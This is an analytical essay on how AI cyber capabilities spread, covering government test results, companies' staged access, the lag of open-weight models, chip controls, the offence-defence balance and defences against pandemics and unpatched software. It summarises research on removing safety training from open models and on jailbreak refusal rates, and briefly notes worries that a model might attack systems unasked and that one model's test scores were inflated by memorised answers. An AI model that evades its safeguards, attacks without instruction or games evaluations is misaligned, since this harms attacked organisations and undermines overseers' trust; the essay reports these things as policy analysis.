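Ten attempts are too few to rank the models reliably, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The average step reached is more informative, at 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the best American models.

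A low success rate isn't very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance on each independent attempt would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Attempts are also cheap, since AISI put the cost of a full-length run at $85 or less for the four models it priced.

However, the simulated network has no defenders watching it and none of the defensive software that many companies use, and the model can set off alarms without consequence. The model also starts with access to the network, and the designers made sure that a route to full control existed. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

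The tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI capped the amount of text each model could process, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap.

AISI measures the trend by estimating the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend. The estimates are least certain for the longest tasks, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. There is good evidence that progress has been fast, but the exact rate is unclear.

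### Why companies hold cyber functions back

OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra because it concluded the model could break into well-protected systems. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company wrote that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules. Three weeks later, it decided that Astra had reached that level.

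OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. This evidence goes beyond AISI's simulation because the software was real and well protected, although OpenAI ran the assessment itself.

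OpenAI first opened the advanced functions to a small group of testers, and planned to offer them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version trained to refuse requests for these functions, with separate software watching for misuse. In tests of attempts to get around this training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors users because the training does not stop every such request. It was also cautious because the model might attack something without being asked.

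Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos Preview. It gave the model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Staged access of this kind is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

Companies have continued to restrict access since October. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws, to a few approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the restriction to fears that malicious users could use the model to make attacks much more powerful. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks because its tools for detecting misuse were not good enough. *Anthropic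 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also limited its own employees' use of the model and might extend the delay in January.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The defenders' head start lasts only until someone publishes a model of similar ability. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones overall. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

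AISI's range comes from comparing two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. Both were further behind on the long simulated attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for cyber even when it was released, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag was longer than seven months.

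This could mean that catching up is harder for open models on long attacks than on short tasks. But AISI has only a few such simulations, and a model may stop because of poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with the four-month figure for cyber, but rates the model's overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

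Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it 6 to 7 months behind on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The gap looks smaller in Anthropic's own tests, where GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on browser software in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months before GLM-5.3 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can catch up faster on one skill than on cyber ability as a whole, but they make it hard to say whether the gap is still narrowing.

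If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months behind can complete tasks only about 35 to 55 per cent as long. But the comparison with the best closed model is somewhat artificial for an attacker, because that model's developer is trying to stop him from using it, and the open model may be the best one he can freely use.

### The dispute over open weights

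People who want developers to withhold the weights of highly capable models argue that an open model adds to what attackers can already do, that nobody can recall it after release, and that users can remove its safeguards. Supporters of release answer that defenders and researchers benefit too, and that withholding weights leaves everyone dependent on a few firms.

The claim that open models add to the danger was poorly supported in 2024. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published that year, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that researchers should judge an open model by its marginal risk, which is how much more harm it lets people do than they could with search engines, existing hacking tools and closed models. Most of the studies they examined had not made that comparison, and they thought the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk.

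The evidence is stronger now. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a working attack in eight hours when Anthropic gave it public information about known browser flaws. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and about $20 of computing. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, so independent tests matter. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios and refused none in tests by the security company Irregular, but warns that memorised code can inflate such results.

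Criminals already use open models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The finding doesn't show how many of those attacks would have failed without the model. The best test would compare similar people with and without the model, as Hong and colleagues did for biology.

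Hardly anyone disputes that openly releasing a model is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that the developer of an open model permanently loses all of these options. People disagree about how much this matters, because a model becomes less useful to attackers as people fix the flaws it can find. But attackers were still exploiting the Windows flaw from Stuxnet six years after the fix, which suggests that this protection is slow and incomplete.

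There is also good evidence that users can remove safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They also produced an altered copy that refused less often but could still do most of its normal work. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the model's weights.

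A developer could instead leave material on attacks out of the training data, so that the model has fewer dangerous abilities for a user to unlock. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot remove the risk completely. Leaving the material out may also make the model less useful to defenders, who often have to understand an attack to stop it.

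Open weights have substantial benefits, as their supporters argue. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to an AI company. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights. Open models are also much cheaper. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 with Claude and estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek. The lower price helps criminals as well as defenders with small budgets.

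However, the best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from closed models. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as serious. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model also helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they show that defenders can gain a great deal without anyone publishing the model's weights.

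Those gains go mainly to people the company approves. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from some security researchers that OpenAI's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without guardrails. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work. The same article puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, which many volunteer software projects could not afford without help.

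Open weights reduce this dependence on a few firms but do not end it. People can keep using a model they have already downloaded, and its developer cannot change it or switch it off. But few companies can afford to train its successor, and those that can may decide not to release its weights. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, but Ding and Anderson report that the company released the latest flagship version without its weights.

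This evidence supports delaying the release of the most capable cyber models more strongly than it supports a permanent ban. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, and the public still eventually gets the benefits of an open model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. That is long enough to warn some software makers but probably far too short for their customers to install the fixes.

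### Chips as a choke point

Chips are computing's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the commercially available machines that print the finest chip patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. Three firms make most of the special memory these chips need. Chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, so an unauthorised group could not set one up in secret.

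AI chips are harder to control than uranium after they leave the factory, because companies buy them by the million for ordinary business and anyone with a credit card can rent time on them. Governments have tried to control them in three ways.

The United States used export controls to ban sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and later extended the controls to more chips and to chip-making equipment. Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

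Location checks are meant to make smuggling easier to detect. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds to come back and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* between them cannot be more than

*d* = *ct* ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Because of network delays, the real distance is shorter than this limit, so confirming which country a chip is in would usually require several servers. The method shows where a chip is but not who is using it or for what.

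Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Two months later, Chinese regulators summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its products. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back doors. Mandatory checks could make smuggling riskier, but they would also give foreign customers another reason to buy chips elsewhere.

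Compute thresholds use the amount of computation that went into a model to decide which developers must follow additional rules. They don't restrict the sale of chips. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, while California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26. These thresholds are useful because a developer can estimate the number of calculations before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

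Such thresholds become outdated quickly. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discusses SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a model nearly as good as the best at the time, for about $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases, so it makes the fall in cost look larger than it was. Buterin also notes that newer models do more of their computation when people use them, which a threshold on training doesn't count.

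### How long the cost barrier lasts

Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed level of ability makes it possible to estimate how long expensive chips can keep a capability scarce. Suppose that training a model to a given level costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls by a factor *f* each year. After *T* years it will have fallen to $1 million when *f*^*T* = 100, which gives

*T* = ln(100) ÷ ln(*f*)

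| Annual fall in cost, *f* | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |

Nobody knows *f* precisely. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). If chips also give about 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year, *f* is about 3.7 (range 2.4 to 6.9), and the time to reach $1 million is about three and a half years (range 2.4 to 5.4).

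The uncertainty is larger than this, because Ho and colleagues studied models released up to 2023 and measured how well those models predicted text, not whether they could carry out an attack. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the improvement appears only when developers train at very large scale. If so, a group with $1 million would benefit less than these figures suggest. But a developer can also train a cheap model partly on the outputs of an expensive one, which may reduce the cost much faster.

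The calculation also applies only to a group that trains its own model. A group that downloads published weights pays only to run the model. So as long as some well-funded company publishes its weights, the relevant delay is the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for open models, rather than the several years it takes for training to become cheap. Chip controls can keep dangerous AI away from small groups for years only if everyone with enough chips to train it also keeps the weights private.

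Chip controls aimed at a rival state face a different time limit, which depends on when that state can make its own advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in China had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells, though it had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

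### American and Chinese policy

The United States has put more effort into controlling chips than weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish weights. The administration has also loosened its controls on chips at times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider individual applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip it had previously blocked. The conditions on these sales included a cap on volume.

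The companies themselves chose to limit Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law letting a federal standards centre decide when a pause in training is justified. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting computing power for AI research but prefers pauses, because they reward developers who make their models safe. In September, the leader of the House Democrats said that AI regulation would be a top priority, and the party won a House majority in November.

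China is moving towards controlling the models themselves. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Chinese companies have started to adjust before the rules are final. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

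These changes could matter more to small groups than any American chip rule has, because Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models. If they stopped and nobody replaced them, the lag between closed and open models could grow from months towards the years shown in the table above. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber-capable models as strategic assets, so it may restrict exports while still developing the same abilities for its own use. GLM-5.3 will remain available in any case, because Z.ai released it under a licence that lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute it.

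## Whether defence can keep up without central control

Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 from circulation, so the owners of vulnerable software have to defend themselves against attackers who use it. Advocates of central control argue that such defences will not keep up with the spread of dangerous tools. If defences could keep up, wide access would be much safer, and governments would have far less reason to monitor everyone who uses the technology.

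### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance compares the difficulty of causing harm with a technology to the difficulty of preventing or limiting that harm. Military scholars often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that any such ratio applies only to a particular aim, kind of attack and set of actors. Computing therefore has no single balance. A bank may be well protected against theft while a nearby hospital has almost no defence against extortion.

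The harm from attacks depends on how much damage each successful attack does, as well as on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and defenders stop 99 per cent of them, so that ten succeed. If each success kills 100 people, 1,000 people die. If each kills 10 million, 100 million die. A Type-1 vulnerability therefore calls for either nearly perfect defence or a way to limit the damage after an attack succeeds.

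Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, took some comfort from death rates in war, which show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that death rates don't measure the balance between offence and defence. Strong defences can prolong a war and raise its death toll, as may have happened in the First World War. The reply adds that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, and that even a temporary advantage can let an attacker destroy a society permanently.

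A shift towards defence does not always help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when neither offence nor defence has much of one, because they then pay for large arsenals and any wars they fight are big. The result is less relevant to small groups, which have no territory to lose and are hard to deter.

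### When both sides get better tools

AI can help attackers and defenders search for the same software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask who gains when both sides' efforts grow together.

In their model, a program contains *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, and the two searches are independent. Defenders fix whatever they find, so attackers are left with the flaws that only they know about, called zero-days. The chance that defenders have missed a given flaw is 1 − *D*/*N*, so the expected number of zero-days is

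*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, more searching helps attackers at first, because two short searches rarely turn up the same flaws. Once each side is finding more than half of them, further searching helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, a chain of French forts that did not extend along the Belgian border. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

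Defenders win in the end only if they have the resources to cover every point of attack and if full coverage of a point actually protects it. Missile defence probably fails this test. Interceptors sometimes miss and can get in each other's way, so a ship cannot rely on them to stop every missile. If attacker and defender both added missiles, the ship would take more hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest pathogens as a subject for future work.

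Their software model leaves out several things that matter for AI. Developers keep adding flaws as they write new code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than developers create them. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders.

Most seriously, the model leaves out whether people install fixes. Suppose both sides find all ten flaws and the developer fixes every one, but a fifth of computers never receive the update. In the model, no zero-days remain, yet attackers can use all ten flaws against those computers. Better search tools would then protect people who update but leave everyone else more exposed.

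### Developing defences first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, without requiring anyone to stop an invention permanently. He argues that even if every possible technology will eventually exist, the order in which they arrive matters, because a defence is most useful if it arrives before the danger. If the defence can't come first, a shorter gap between the two leaves less time for a disaster. For example, he would speed up the monitoring of disease outbreaks but hesitate to speed up DNA synthesis machines.

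Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, apply the idea to whole groups of technologies. They would favour defences such as vaccines, substitutes that carry less risk, and safety technologies, which could include a lock built into a DNA synthesiser. Their main precedent is low-emission energy, which governments promoted to limit climate change. But governments already knew burning coal was harmful when they subsidised solar panels. With AI or synthetic biology, they would often have to predict the harm. Sandbrink and colleagues think people can sometimes predict it and change when technologies arrive.

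Where destruction keeps its advantage permanently, as Bostrom thinks possible, getting the order right only buys time.

Buterin wants to speed up defences, on the condition that they don't give more power to a central authority. He calls this programme d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent, but that he also takes seriously the fear that AI will create a totalitarian world government.

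In *d/acc*, Buterin claims that decentralised politics thrives where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of general conflict that ends in rule by the strongest. His favourable examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where many people long lived beyond the reach of states. He contrasts both with the castles of medieval lords. But castles were excellent defences, which suggests that it also matters who can afford a defence. His claim is plausible, but a few examples are not enough to test it.

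Buterin explains the programme by removing one part at a time. If people drop "defensive" and speed up everything, they may avoid dictatorship by one group, but they remain at constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent power as their protector. If they drop "decentralised", the authority in charge of safety may itself become dangerous. He cites government funding of risky virus research, which he thinks may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus spreads through the air. The pandemic's origin is still disputed, but the example of the World Health Organization doesn't depend on it. If people drop "acceleration" and try to slow technology in general, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

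The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that AI may arrive before the defences. His critics think AI could match human ability in three years and reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability, three years later. They argue that nobody could renovate the world's buildings and rewrite its software in that time, so someone would also have to slow the dangerous technology. Buterin partly accepts this. He is open to legal liability and, if necessary, a temporary shutdown of most industrial AI hardware, but he calls both stopgaps because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. His programme therefore still depends on how soon the defences can work.

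### Stopping an epidemic with imperfect measures

Unlike defenders of software, defenders against disease do not have to cover every point of attack. An epidemic shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average (a reproduction number, *R*, below 1). Several partial measures can together achieve this, and many of them work against any airborne disease, natural or engineered.

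Clean indoor air is the most general of these measures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region, 316 of which had mechanical ventilation. With the strongest ventilation, students' risk of infection was at least 80 per cent lower than in classrooms that relied on windows. Schools did not install the systems at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for the amount of clean air a building needs during an outbreak, but it is voluntary unless a government or building owner adopts it.

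Far-ultraviolet light kills microbes in the air but barely penetrates skin, so lamps can run in occupied rooms. In a British experiment published in 2022, five lamps reduced the level of an airborne bacterium in a room-sized chamber by 98 per cent. The effect on illness may be much smaller, because people also infect each other in rooms without lamps. A trial of germicidal ultraviolet light in four Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, found about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could have been due to chance. A further analysis of the same data estimated the reduction at 12 per cent.

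Wastewater monitoring can provide an early warning, though it prevents no infections by itself. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anybody there had developed paralysis, and health officials offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine. Those scientists knew what they were looking for, but to find an unfamiliar engineered virus, a laboratory would have to sequence much of the genetic material in a sample and recognise that something was wrong. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the American wastewater system from about $125 million to $25 million.

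Masks are cheap and easy to store, but they only work if people wear them. A trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh combined free masks with a campaign to promote them. Proper use rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 fell by about 9 per cent. Tight-fitting respirators filter much better than the cloth and surgical masks in that trial, but people would still have to be persuaded to use them.

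A vaccine can end an epidemic that other measures only slow. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, wants to cut this to 100 days. Researchers estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2024 that developing a vaccine that quickly, along with more manufacturing capacity, could have prevented about 8 million deaths by the end of 2021. But in August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest to develop.

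Buterin imagines several of these measures working together in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect a new virus. About 60 per cent of people then put on masks, and stay at home if they test positive. Within two months the pandemic has disappeared.

He doesn't give a reproduction number, but some illustrative figures show how the defence could work. Suppose *R* starts at 3 and filtration cuts transmission by 40 per cent:

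3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8

Now suppose 60 per cent of people take precautions that cut their onward transmission by 80 per cent:

1.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.94

The epidemic shrinks, but only just. Changing any one of the assumptions slightly makes it grow again.

| What changes | *R* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 |
| 50 per cent of people take precautions, not 60 | 1.08 |
| Filtration cuts transmission by 30 per cent, not 40 | 1.09 |
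| Precautions cut onward transmission by 60 per cent, not 80 | 1.15 |
| *R* starts at 4, not 3 | 1.25 |
| A third of transmission happens at home, where nothing changes | 1.62 |

The assumption about homes reduces the estimated protection most. If nobody filters the air or wears a mask at home, better filters in offices and schools cannot make up for it. The last row somewhat overstates the problem, since a household soon runs out of people to infect, but it shows why measurements from a single room can be misleading.

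Defence could also fail because too few people take part. With the other figures unchanged, at least 56 per cent of people would have to take precautions, more than the Bangladesh campaign achieved even with free masks. A frightening disease might persuade more people, and they would know from Buterin's testers when the danger was real.

Even if every assumption held, infections would decline slowly at an *R* of 0.94. If each round of infection took five days, new cases would take more than seven weeks to halve, so the pandemic would not disappear in two months. These measures would be more useful for holding down infections until a vaccine arrived than for ending the pandemic. They are worth having even without an attack, because they also reduce ordinary illness.

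### Software that nobody updates

Engineers know how to write much safer software than most people use. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a mathematical proof that the C code of seL4, the small core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. In a later American military project, professional hackers who already had access to one part of a helicopter's computer could not get from there into the critical systems, which seL4 kept separate.

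The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. Linux has tens of millions of lines, so nobody can simply do the same for all of it. It takes less work to write new code in languages that rule out common memory errors. Google did this with Android, and memory errors fell from 76 per cent of the system's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20 per cent in 2025.

Secure systems are adopted slowly because they still have to run old programs and work with old equipment. Buyers also find it hard to tell whether a product is secure, so they have little reason to pay more for one that is. When Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, about two in five Windows computers still ran it.

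In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan see reason for optimism in the record of automated tools, which for years have found software flaws on a scale beyond human ability. Anyone can download many of these tools, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who fund them and know their own systems better than attackers do. But that record is only a partial guide to newer AI models, which can do more than find flaws. GPT-6 Astra, for example, also combined them into a working attack on a hardened browser.

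AI can also write fixes for software flaws. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by an American defence research agency, competing systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. If that rate held for real software, AI could fix about 80% of the flaws it found.

Results from 2026 are much less even. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said that more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Many were recent discoveries, so the figure is better evidence of the size of the backlog than of how long it will last. Mozilla cleared its share quickly. It said that Firefox 150, released the same month, fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla has a paid security team and can send updates automatically to millions of users.

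Volunteers who maintain widely used software have limited resources. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, largely because people were submitting worthless reports written by AI. Maintainers still have to decide which reports are real and check that a fix does not break anything.

Installing fixes takes even longer. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the exploited flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, and that the median time to do so was 32 days. The security company VulnCheck found that almost a third of the flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2025 were being exploited on or before the day they became public.

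These figures suggest that AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them, though they do not give a precise ratio because no one has measured both across the same large set of software. AI favours defenders where a well-staffed developer controls updates, and may favour attackers elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They call Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, important but insufficient.

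### Defending against machines that do not exist

Advanced nanotechnology offers nothing to measure, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions still help show what a defence would need. If destroying a replicator is easier than building one, as Freitas expected, defenders might win wherever they were present in large numbers. They would also need to be present almost everywhere replicators could multiply, because a few replicators that escaped could rebuild the whole population.

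Timing would matter even more than it does with a disease. Suppose an attacker and a defender each start with one machine, and both populations double every 1,000 seconds, as in Drexler's calculation. A defender who starts an hour late will be 3.6 doublings behind, with about one-twelfth as many machines as the attacker. The defender could avoid this only by having a large stock ready or by cutting off the attacker's materials.

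This is a reason to prepare a defence before anyone releases a replicator, but it isn't evidence about whether such machines are possible. Such a defence would also create a problem for d/acc, because a network of defensive machines covering the planet would be extremely powerful. Unless many independent groups could inspect and limit it, whoever ran the network would be the kind of central authority Buterin wants to avoid.

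### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI models into defensive software and planning how to recover from major attacks. For biology, her suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and treatments that work against many pathogens. She offers these as sketches, since she is not a specialist in either field.

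Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of a dangerous model, and forecasters can do so by giving earlier warning of what the next one will do. Toner supports both approaches.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, so defenders against cyberattacks have little time before a new capability becomes openly available. A browser company can find flaws, fix them and send out an update in that time, but a hospital probably can't replace a scanner that runs on an obsolete operating system. A vaccine developed in 100 days would be ready just about in time, but the factories to make billions of doses would have to exist already, and fitting new ventilation to a country's schools would take years. A few months are therefore most useful to defenders who have already made the slower preparations.

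Biology is an early test of whether governments use the time. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens. Since then the United States has adopted stronger DNA screening rules, though they are not yet fully in force. It has also cancelled vaccine projects that might have shortened the response to an attack. Toner admits that the strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years.

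In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor defend a related position they call resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They would place the main defences where an attack does its damage instead of inside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the user is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. Email filters, browser warnings and secure operating systems can stop the theft, whichever model wrote the message.

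Narayanan and Kapoor think that attempts to stop the spread of AI make society brittle, because one leak or cheaper training method could defeat the whole defence. They think early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers would help in almost any future. They acknowledge that wider release of open models could strengthen defenders if AI remains a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue such releases cautiously and be ready to change course.

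The history of computer security also exposes a weakness in the argument that defence can keep up without central control. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites, before companies improved their defences. Society could recover from those attacks and learn from them, but an engineered pandemic could kill a large part of the population, so defences against it would have to work the first time.

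*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on AI capabilities, which seems more sensible than choosing one or the other. Limits achieve little unless people use the delay to build defences, and many defences will be late without that delay. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short term. They disagree with moderate supporters of control mainly about how long restrictions should last and how intrusive they may become.

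### Who pays

Many of these defences benefit people who do not pay for them. An office owner who installs air filters pays the whole bill, but much of the benefit goes to people the office workers would otherwise have infected. Similarly, millions of companies may use the same free software while a few volunteers maintain its security. Each beneficiary has a reason to let somebody else pay, so society gets too little protection.

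Buterin wants to fund such work without letting a central planner choose the projects. One method he has supported, quadratic funding, gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, with a matching fund making up the difference. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is due $10,000:

(100 × √1)² = 10,000

One person who gives $100 attracts no extra money, since (√100)² is 100. The method rewards broad support, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest. A well-known app attracts more donors than an obscure component on which thousands of programs depend. Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors compare pairs of projects by how much each contributed to a particular result, and competing AI models extend those judgments to the rest.

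TodayOnChain reports that Buterin has committed about $45 million of his own money to open and secure software, hardware and biotechnology. That is a large sum for volunteer projects, but less than a tenth of the value of the mRNA contracts the American government cancelled in 2025. Private donors could pay for important software repairs, but they are unlikely to fund clean air in every school or keep vaccine factories on standby.

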